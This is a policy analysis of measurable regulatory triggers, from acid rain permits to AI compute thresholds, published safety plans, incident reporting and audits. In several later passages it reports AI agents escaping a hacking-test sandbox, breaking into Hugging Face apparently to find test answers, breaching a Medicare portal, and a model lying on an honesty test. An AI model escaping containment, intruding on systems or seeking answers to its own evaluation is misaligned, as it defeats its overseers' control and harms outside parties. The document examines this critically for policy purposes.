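After 1970, regulators focused mainly on sulphur dioxide levels near the ground around each power plant. Many power companies responded by building taller chimneys. This improved local readings but left the harm largely intact, because the gas travelled further before it came down and more acid reached lakes and forests hundreds of miles away.

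In 1990 Congress created the acid rain programme, which set a national limit on emissions from power stations and divided it into permits, each good for one ton. A company that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that could not. From 1995, the largest and dirtiest plants had to surrender a permit for every ton that left their chimneys, so building a taller chimney no longer helped them comply. Most other plants joined in 2000.

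The monitoring was unusually strict. Instruments in each chimney measured the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas around the clock, and the plants sent hourly figures to the EPA. Testers regularly checked the instruments against a separate reference method. When a monitor broke down, the plant had to fill the gap with a figure that was likely to be too high, and that figure rose the longer the monitor was out of action. A company that used a breakdown to hide a dirty day, the equivalent of polluting between the six-day readings in Zou's study, would therefore have had to surrender extra permits.

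Cheating would have made little financial sense even without criminal penalties for false data. For each ton not covered by a permit, a company paid a fine of $2,000, adjusted for inflation, and lost one of the following year's permits. For much of the 1990s a permit cost between $100 and $200. At those prices, a company with even a one in ten chance of being caught would have done as well to buy the permit.

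Power stations emitted nearly 16 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990, about 11 million in 2000 and about 5 million in 2010, well under the limit. Almost every plant complied. A separate network of collectors, which the companies did not control, also recorded much less sulphate in the rain of the eastern states.

Part of the decline had other causes. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper in the Midwest, so some plants would have switched to it without the programme. Tighter rules and cheap natural gas caused much of the later decline. But emissions from the covered plants dropped sharply in 1995, the first year they needed permits, and that timing is hard to attribute to railway deregulation alone.

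One flaw in the measure was that companies could trade permits ton for ton, even though a ton released upwind of a large city harms more people than a ton released over empty country. A rule that priced each ton by the damage it did would have protected more people, but the EPA would have had to estimate that damage for every plant, and the companies would have disputed each estimate. Congress accepted a slightly worse measure that was harder to dispute and still removed most of the harm.

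### When a countable rule works

These cases differ in what the regulator counted, how easily a firm could change the count without changing anything else, and who checked it:

| What the regulator counts | Close to the harm? | Costly to fake? | Independently checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | Partly | No, an extra report is cheap | Rarely, since a useless report brings no penalty |
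| Banks' own estimates of risk | Yes, if honest | No | Partly, since supervisors approve the models |
| Air quality every sixth day | Yes | No, polluters know the schedule | Yes |
| A bank's total assets | Loosely | Yes | Yes |
| Sulphur dioxide in the chimney | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A firm under pressure will look for the cheapest way to improve its number. The rule works if the cheapest way is to reduce the harm, and each of the three conditions rules out an alternative. If the measure is close to the harm, the firm cannot do what the builders of tall chimneys did, which was to improve the number honestly while leaving people in as much danger as before. If the measure is costly to fake, the firm cannot cheaply report a better figure without changing its conduct. Faking is costly mainly because of independent checks, since a false figure is expensive only if somebody is likely to detect it.

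The conditions can conflict. German regulators replaced a crude measure with one that was closer to the harm but easier to fake. Behn and colleagues' results suggest that this can be a bad trade. Total assets are harder to fake, since a bank can hardly hide $2 billion in loans, but they are a poor guide to risk because a bank can be dangerous at any size. The acid rain programme avoided the conflict, as few regulators can, because the harmful substance itself passed through a pipe where an instrument could measure it.

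A measure also has to track harm closely in extreme cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result implies that a measure that tracks harm well on average can still do damage when firms optimise for it, if it is occasionally wrong by a very large amount. A regulator who tests a measure on ordinary firms, before any of them has a reason to game it, may therefore trust it too much.

A regulator cannot secure independence just by hiring an outside firm. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* reports that some Chinese cities gave other contracts to the outside companies that ran their pollution monitors, and that air pollution dropped around the time the cities signed them. A reform led to more of these contracts where officials were still young enough for promotion and so had the most to gain from low pollution readings. It had no effect where officials were 58 or older.

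Five cases are too few to prove a general pattern, and the acid rain programme had other advantages, such as a small number of large plants that could not move. Still, the programme is strong evidence that countable rules need not be shallow, because Congress passed one that was effective. An AI regulator would find the design hard to copy. The sulphur monitors measured a harm that occurred every hour, whereas AI incident reports depend on what companies notice and choose to disclose, and the worst harms from AI may give a regulator nothing to count until it is too late to prevent them.

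## Compute thresholds in AI law

A bank's accounts show whether it is above an asset threshold, but a company that trains an AI model has to calculate whether it is above a compute threshold, because nobody can determine the amount of training compute from the finished model.

### Estimating training compute

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers split the training text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer first predicts what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

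*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26.

An outsider can make a separate estimate from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Chips in a real training run might reach 40% of that speed, so about 10,000 of them would be needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in three months. A cloud company that rented out the chips could make this estimate without seeing the model, and a regulator could ask questions if the company's estimate was far from the developer's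 figure.

Many leading developers no longer publish the numbers needed for either calculation, so the public usually cannot do it, and outsiders' guesses differ widely. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, wrote in an explainer on California's law that no current model had reached 10^26 FLOP and that this threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The second claim cannot be right, because Meta's 2024 model was already within a factor of three of the threshold. In November 2026 David Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

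### What each threshold triggers

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and its hardware, and report serious incidents. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The rules began to apply to new models in August 2025.

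California's SB 53 has two tiers of requirements. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a developer that reaches only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that also has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety plan. The law sets no standard for what these documents say. Brookings estimated that the law covered five to eight companies.

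New York also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). Its law resembles California's and requires transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American compute threshold for AI. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the federal government about their training plans, describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. The threshold for models trained on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10^23 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A federal threshold may return, because a bill drafted by Anthropic with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP was circulating in Congress in October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety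 Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators would prefer to measure danger directly, but they cannot do so until the model exists, and experts disagree about how to test for many dangers. A developer can estimate compute before training begins. Heim and Koessler think this is one of several features that make compute suitable for deciding which models deserve attention. Compute is also easy to calculate, and an outsider can check it without learning the developer's secrets.

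The case for compute thresholds also depends on a link between compute and capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Better prediction tends to bring better performance on other tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or it fails at a job people rely on it to do. These links are only tendencies, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm".

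The threshold also excludes small companies without a separate exemption. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Few companies could approach the threshold by accident, and any company that can pay for such a run can also afford to report it.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is also hard to game. With a given method, a developer that trains less to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model, and so probably a less dangerous one. Similarly, the bank that stopped growing at $49 billion stayed smaller, and so probably posed less risk. The argument is weaker when methods improve, because developers can then train a stronger model with the same compute.

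### Why a fixed line goes out of date

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold written into law is a poor way to predict which models will be dangerous. Better data, further training and new designs can make a model more capable without a matching increase in compute. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters but outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters released only seven months earlier.

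That example overstates the gap, because the smaller model was trained on more data, about 15 trillion tokens against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the formula, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. The smaller model therefore won with less than a twentieth of the parameters but about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction in seven months is still a serious problem for a fixed threshold, though Falcon was probably inefficient for its time.

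The wider trend is slower. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. Heim and Koessler report that the compute in large training runs has meanwhile grown about fourfold a year. If both trends continued from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, they would give these figures:

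| Years later | FLOP needed to match the original model | FLOP in the largest new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After about 25 months, a developer could match the original model with less than 10^25 FLOP and so stay below the European threshold. The timing is uncertain because Ho and colleagues estimated that each halving takes 5 to 14 months, which puts the tenfold fall between 17 months and nearly four years. Their data also ended in 2023.

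Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are ordinary by the standards of the day and misses more that would once have counted as the most advanced. The first problem is already visible in Europe. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Sacks complains that the same number in the Anthropic draft is about 100 times below the leading models. At fourfold growth a year, a threshold set at the level of the leading models falls that far behind in a little over three years, so his figure is about what one would expect for a threshold from 2023.

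As developers need less compute to train equally capable models, regulators have a reason to lower the threshold, but they may have a reason to raise it if models of a certain size turn out to be fairly harmless or if society learns to cope with what those models can do. For example, a model that could find weaknesses in most companies' software is more dangerous when it first appears than three years later, when the companies have used similar models to fix those weaknesses. Heim and Koessler conclude that it is unclear whether the threshold should go up or down, and they propose reviewing it as evidence arrives.

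### Compute as a cost

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball objects to the incentives that compute thresholds create. Asset thresholds distort some of a bank's decisions, but banks, like most companies, still want to grow. Compute is an expense that developers would try to reduce even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

The law probably adds little to the largest developers' reasons for using more efficient methods. At the invented prices above, a method that saved 10% of a 10^26 run would be worth $14 million regardless of the law. These companies also tend to spend their savings on making a stronger model, which is why training runs have kept growing while methods improved. The law's effect should be greatest on a medium-sized company planning a run just above the threshold, because a slightly more efficient method would exempt it from the duties.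 Like the power companies' tall chimneys, the method would improve the reading without reducing the danger. Heim and Koessler reply that gradual improvements in method are ordinary technical progress, so developers are not circumventing the rule. That fairly describes the developers' motive, but the regulator still loses oversight of the model.

Ball thinks governments then face two bad choices. If they keep raising the threshold to follow the most advanced models, they regulate only the largest companies, which in his view already took safety seriously. If they leave it alone, they eventually regulate much of the industry.

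The first half of this argument looks weaker now than when he made it in 2024. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A rule that covered only the largest developers would have covered OpenAI. The second half seems to have held up better, given the number of models that have passed the European threshold.

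### Training that comes later

Developers continue to train a model after the initial run, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. They also give it tools and teach it to work through problems in steps. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the initial training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. Yet such enhancements could match the gain from five to 20 times more initial training.

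If a model's initial training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, spending another 14% on enhancements would bring the total to 9.1 × 10^24, still under the EU threshold. By those estimates, the model could then perform like one with between 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP of initial training and no enhancements. This comparison slightly overstates the loophole, because developers of larger models use the same techniques and stay ahead. But if the danger depends on what a model can do rather than how it ranks against other models, the threshold still fails to cover a model it was meant to cover.

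Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the initial training run, because later training added little to the total and companies that adapt a model repeatedly would have to keep recalculating. That advice is now out of date. By mid-2025, the AI company xAI was reporting that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the initial training, so counting only the initial run would have missed about half the total. The AI Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data toward the total, and California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

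Neither law counts the compute a model uses after release. Many models now give better answers when they work on a question for longer, and a customer can pay for that. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that this shift undermines rules built on the size of the initial training run. A regulator could try to add up the compute used to produce answers, but the total would depend on how customers used the model. The developer could not know it in advance, so compute would lose one of the advantages that made it attractive as a measure.

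Ball also cites the Japanese company Sakana AI, which used very little new compute to combine existing open models into one that did better on benchmarks than either of the originals. An official would have to decide whether to include the compute used to train the original models, and two officials could reasonably disagree.

### A filter and the duties behind it

These criticisms would be decisive if compute determined which precautions a company had to take, but Heim and Koessler want to use it only to choose which models regulators look at first. Regulators would then test each of those models to decide which precautions it needs. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions to start at the threshold, as long as the regulator could lift them once tests showed they were unnecessary.

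Ball disagrees with them on a narrower point than his title suggests. He accepts that governments could keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs, but objects to using compute to decide which models to regulate. They therefore mainly disagree about how much a law should demand of a model before anyone has tested it.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, defends a compute threshold that covers too many models on the ground that over-inclusion imposes little burden when the duty is only procedural. Suppose a threshold covers 40 models, of which four are dangerous. Requiring a report costing $100,000 for each model would waste $3.6 million on the 36 harmless ones, whereas a six-month wait for approval would cause their developers to lose a combined 18 years of sales.

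A threshold that covers too many models also takes up the regulator's time. An office with enough specialists to examine ten models a year gains little from 40 reports unless it can tell which ten to read. Investigators had the same problem with banks' suspicious activity reports. The office could sort the reports by compute or number of users, but it would still need someone who can judge the difficult cases.

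California's requirements are largely procedural, while Europe also requires developers to test their models, reduce the risks and secure their hardware. These measures cost money, so an outdated compute threshold does more harm to a small developer in Europe than it would in California. This gives some support to Sacks's warning that the draft federal bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", but how much depends on what the final bill requires.

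Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and a light duty does not prevent it. In Europe, the Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. California would have to change the definition in its law to cover such a model. The state's Department of Technology advises the legislature on that definition.

### Regulating the company

Ball later proposed an alternative with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would impose duties on large developers based on features of the company, for example when its yearly spending on AI research passed a set amount. Some dangers have little to do with any one model's training run. A spy can steal a company's research secrets, or the company can give an unreleased model too much freedom inside its own network. A compute threshold for each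 model also makes little sense when the company updates the model every few weeks.

This would avoid most of the accounting problems above. A developer could not escape the threshold by merging two models or by moving compute from training to answering questions. But research spending is also a cost, so Ball's first objection to compute still applies. The objection is weaker here because a company would have to shrink its whole research programme to get under the line, whereas a more efficient training method might be enough to get under a compute threshold.

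A revenue threshold avoids the objection because no company wants to reduce its revenue. California uses revenue to decide which companies have its stricter duties, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet on sale would have only the lighter duties, however powerful its model was. A test based on spending would not have this drawback.

Neither version covers a small developer that matches an older frontier model at low cost. The best argument for leaving such developers out is that new dangers should appear first at the companies that spend the most, which gives everyone else some warning. That warning is useful only if the government learns what the large companies discover. Spending is also as countable as FLOPs, so lawmakers who moved from one to the other would be replacing one proxy for risk with another, possibly better one.

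### Evidence of risk or a reason to look

The executive order treated a large training run as a reason to seek information. California's law takes a similar approach. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and that the state still has to get some decisions right, including which companies to cover.

The EU's AI Act goes further than the order, because it presumes from compute alone that a model has high-impact capabilities and imposes duties to reduce risk on that basis. Heim and Koessler judged both to be mostly in line with using compute as a filter. That seems slightly generous to the AI Act, which classes a model as a systemic risk without any official having to examine it, until the provider successfully contests the presumption.

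The qualification is also easily lost in news coverage. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) described the Commission's guidelines as help for models "it has determined have systemic risks", although the Commission had made no such finding about most of them. A reader could reasonably conclude that officials had tested the models above the threshold, and perhaps that they had cleared those below it.

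### Whether compute thresholds win votes

Politicians who chose compute thresholds to win credit would presumably mention them, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave little prominence to the one in SB 53. When he signed the bill, he promoted its incident reports, whistleblower protections and yearly advice on updating the law (Governor of California, 2025). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced four new proposals in its headlines: emergency shutdown authority, baseline standards for all AI developers, mandatory outside oversight, and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors. None is a compute threshold, and standards for all developers would make the existing threshold matter less. Newsom had earlier vetoed SB 1047, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

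This is what one would expect if he wanted credit and knew that a FLOP count would bring none. Voters can picture an emergency shutdown. Sacks has a large following, but his post attacking the 10^25 threshold had only 133 likes when 24/7 Wall St. reported it. The people who care about the number mostly work in the industry or in policy. A politician might want to please them, but that is different from putting on a show for the public.

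Officials' need for a rule they can administer explains compute thresholds much better than a bias toward showy measures does. Officials had to decide which models to cover before the models existed, with few staff and no accepted test of danger. It is hard to name a more effective trigger, at a similar cost, that lawmakers passed over because it was less visible. Capability tests cost more and come too late to serve as the first filter, while spending and revenue are at least as easy to count as compute. The choice of compute is therefore not good evidence of such a bias.

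Low public visibility may do more damage after the law has passed. A threshold needs regular revision, but few voters will reward the official who revises it or notice if nobody does. The Treasury's threshold for cash reports has likewise gone out of date. Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend its threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so. The Commission had not committed to a change, and Rijo still gave the threshold as 10^25 in October. Companies that have planned around a number want it to stay the same, and the Commission may also be unsure whether to raise or lower it, so the delay is not necessarily neglect.

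## Registrations, published safety plans and incident reports

Many of the requirements that AI safety laws place on developers are to produce a document, such as a register entry for a system, a published safety plan or an accident report. Whether the document reduces risk depends on who reads it and what that reader can do in response.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if organisations use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, marking exams or policing. Providers must enter these systems in an EU database before selling them, and the public will be able to read most of the information, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. National authorities can learn from an entry that a system exists and then decide whether to inspect it, but the entry is not an approval.

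Providers can also exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules by judging, for example, that a hiring system performs only a narrow procedural task. They must still register these systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration, but the European Parliament and national governments refused and shortened the entry instead, as the law firm Cooley explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed two of the entry's nine items. Statewatch's *Annex II* lists these as the member states where the provider offers the system and a short summary of why the system is not high-risk.

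An entry for software that sorts job applications will therefore name the exemption that the provider claims, but it need not explain why the software qualifies. Readers cannot tell from the database whether "sorting" means ranking the candidates. The provider must still write down its reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it. But an official has to suspect an entry before asking, and a bare entry gives little cause for suspicion, so the reasoning may never be checked.

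Here lawmakers kept the part of a filing that officials can count and dropped the part that explains it. This saved providers little work, since they must still write the full assessment. But it is weak evidence that lawmakers prefer countable rules, because they were reducing paperwork under pressure from industry, and the Commission's alternative would have left authorities unaware that these systems existed.

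Because technical standards were late, the amendments also postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to a news report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they did not postpone the separate article containing the duty to register. Read literally, the law required companies to register high-risk systems 16 months before the rules that define them took effect.

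### Filing and testing in China

Filing an AI system with the Chinese government can require testing as well as paperwork. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The procedure for chatbots, under rules from 2023, is more demanding. The company tests its model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with information about its training data and a list of the keywords it blocks. Officials then put their own questions to the model before the file goes to Beijing. In practice, the company cannot open the service to the public until the officials are satisfied.

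A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests a company must run on its own model. The company must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern what the model writes, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of copyright. It draws at least 1,000 of the questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

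The regulator publishes running totals. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the procedure, 238 of them that year. The total mainly reflects the industry's growth, but each entry also means that somebody tested a model and could have rejected it.

Chinese chatbots commonly refuse questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square that foreign models answer. The filing system is not the only cause, since other Chinese laws would push companies to censor their models anyway. The refusals are still good evidence that a register can change how models behave if officials test the models and can keep them off the market.

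The rules change the behaviour that officials test. A pass mark that allows one unacceptable answer in ten may be tolerable for embarrassing text, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a weapon. The rules also apply only to public services, so a company that uses a dangerous model only internally does not have to file anything.

### Who checks a published safety plan

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no such test between the filing and the release. Large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must follow the plan, but no official has to approve it. If a developer violates its plan, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

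Much of the publicly known checking has come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. Its first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI released in February. OpenAI replied that its plan required extra safeguards only if a model combined a high hacking risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the plan's wording was "ambiguous".

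The next dispute is harder to attribute to wording. In May, OpenAI published a new plan for complying with the law, in which it promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. By September it had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of the four, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework and given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says the older framework does not cover loss of control.

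Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI skipped the assessment or only the label. If it skipped only the label, it could fix the breach by adding four numbers to a web page, which would make nobody safer. If it skipped the assessment, a check that any reader could do in a few minutes revealed a gap in its work on a danger that its own agents had just demonstrated. Either way, the watchdog could raise the question only because OpenAI had made a specific public promise.

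The law gives developers a reason to avoid such promises. Suppose two developers both fail to test a model for loss of control. One promised a rating for every model, while the other promised to "consider loss of control where appropriate". Only the first has clearly broken its plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to" developers "to choose what the rules are". A careful lawyer would advise the first developer to make next year's plan vaguer. The attorney general would struggle to enforce a vague plan, though journalists could still criticise it.

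The penalty is also small. A developer that barely meets the law's $500 million revenue test takes in $1 million in less than a day. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million.

Large developers must file another document that the public never sees. They send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, though it also runs a cybersecurity centre. The law does not require the office to test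 the summary's claims or to reply, so a developer could report a serious danger in its own network accurately and on time without anyone having to act on it.

### An incident that did not count

An incident that showed the danger inside a developer's network became public in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked their test environment to the outside, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

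OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. A fourth covers models that dangerously deceive their developer, unless they do so in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agents escaped during a test. An official from the emergency office told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

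The EU's definitions are broader. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act sets these deadlines for a first report on the most capable models:

| Incident | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | None, unless it also causes injury or catastrophic harm |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | None, unless it also causes injury or catastrophic harm |
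| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from one of the listed incidents |

California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, although a lawyer might dispute whether the code covers a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

California's exemption for tests is sensible, because developers run dangerous-capability tests in order to see bad behaviour. An office that received a report on every one would soon have too many to review, like the investigators who receive banks' defensive filings. But the exemption should cover only what happens within the test. A rule could require a report whenever a model enters a computer system that its developer has no permission to use. Officials could apply that rule easily, it would produce few reports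 from ordinary testing, and it would require a report even if nobody had died. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

Even a reportable incident may not become public, because developers file through a confidential portal. From 2027, the emergency office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report that combines the incidents and removes the companies' names. The report must also leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or weaken a developer's security, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. Legislators may therefore learn, for example, that there were four incidents but not that one company caused three of them. They can respond by changing the law or calling a hearing only if the report gives them enough detail.

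### What 19 incidents can mean

OpenAI published far more than California required. By 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On a chart by publication date, incidents would appear to increase through the autumn, although most happened in May or June. Even a chart by date of occurrence couldn't show whether OpenAI's agents misbehave more than those of a company that has published nothing.

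The number of reports depends on three things:

*reports = incidents × share noticed × share disclosed*

Suppose a company has 40 incidents in one year, notices half of them and discloses a fifth of those, filing 4 reports. The next year it has 20 incidents, notices 80% of them and discloses all of those, filing 16 reports. Reports have quadrupled even though incidents have halved. A minister who promised to reduce the number of reports would be rewarding the company for noticing and disclosing a smaller share of its incidents, as it did in the first year.

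A case in Australia shows how a count of incident reports can miss a known type of harm. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Any official Australian tally would have omitted the breach for about three months.

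The published total of 19 cases may also be incomplete. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November. The suit alleges that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. But if a state with subpoena powers cannot establish the total, the published figure is weak evidence of how many incidents have occurred.

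A regulator could estimate how many incidents go unreported by using the ones that outsiders discover. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, and Mission Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Suppose victims and journalists independently find ten incidents in a year, and the company had already reported six of them. Its reports would then cover about 60% of incidents, so 19 reports would suggest about 32 incidents in all. This estimate would probably be too low, because the incidents that outsiders notice are also the hardest for a company to keep quiet. It would still be more useful than the number of reports alone, as would the average delay between an incident and its report.

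### What the documents have changed

The argument for these duties starts from governments' lack of information. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits leaves people exposed. Requiring companies to disclose what they know imposes little burden and lets officials learn in the meantime. They accept that California still has to strengthen independent testing and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so they could have the same weaknesses in their reporting thresholds.

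Filings also put companies on record. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that knowingly publishes a false reassurance can face a penalty before any disaster happens. Published documents may also help courts decide whether harm was foreseeable. Bonta argues in his suit that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. A developer that has published test results showing that a model is good at hacking will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen such an attack.

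Some evidence suggests that the laws have changed what developers write. OpenAI describes the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the plan it published in May, as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". Its contents page uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk" and California's term "critical safety incident". The laws seem to have led OpenAI to promise an assessment of loss of control that its older framework did not include.

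There is much less evidence of safer conduct, because four months later OpenAI had published none of the promised tiers. Its incident disclosures are also weak evidence, because California's law did not require them and Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Public embarrassment and the attorney general's investigation are more likely explanations for the later disclosures.

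A legal duty adds something to a voluntary promise because the state can enforce it. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a plan that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the limit did not apply to a model for coding, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Critics could only complain, but since January a large developer that did the same in California would have had to defend its reading of the plan to an attorney general who could take it to court.

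The law may already have made some developers more careful, but it is less than a year old, and a company that delayed a model because its own plan required more tests would have little reason to announce it. The state would find out only if an employee came forward or if somebody had access to the company's internal records.

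## Outside audits of AI developers

An outside auditor could examine records that the public never sees, so governments have begun to ask AI companies to hire one. Audits are easy to count, but how much an audit reveals depends on its terms, which usually get less attention than the announcement.

### What an audit needs

Suppose an AI company tells the government that its monitoring system will stop any agent that tries to leave a test environment, and hires an auditor to confirm this claim.

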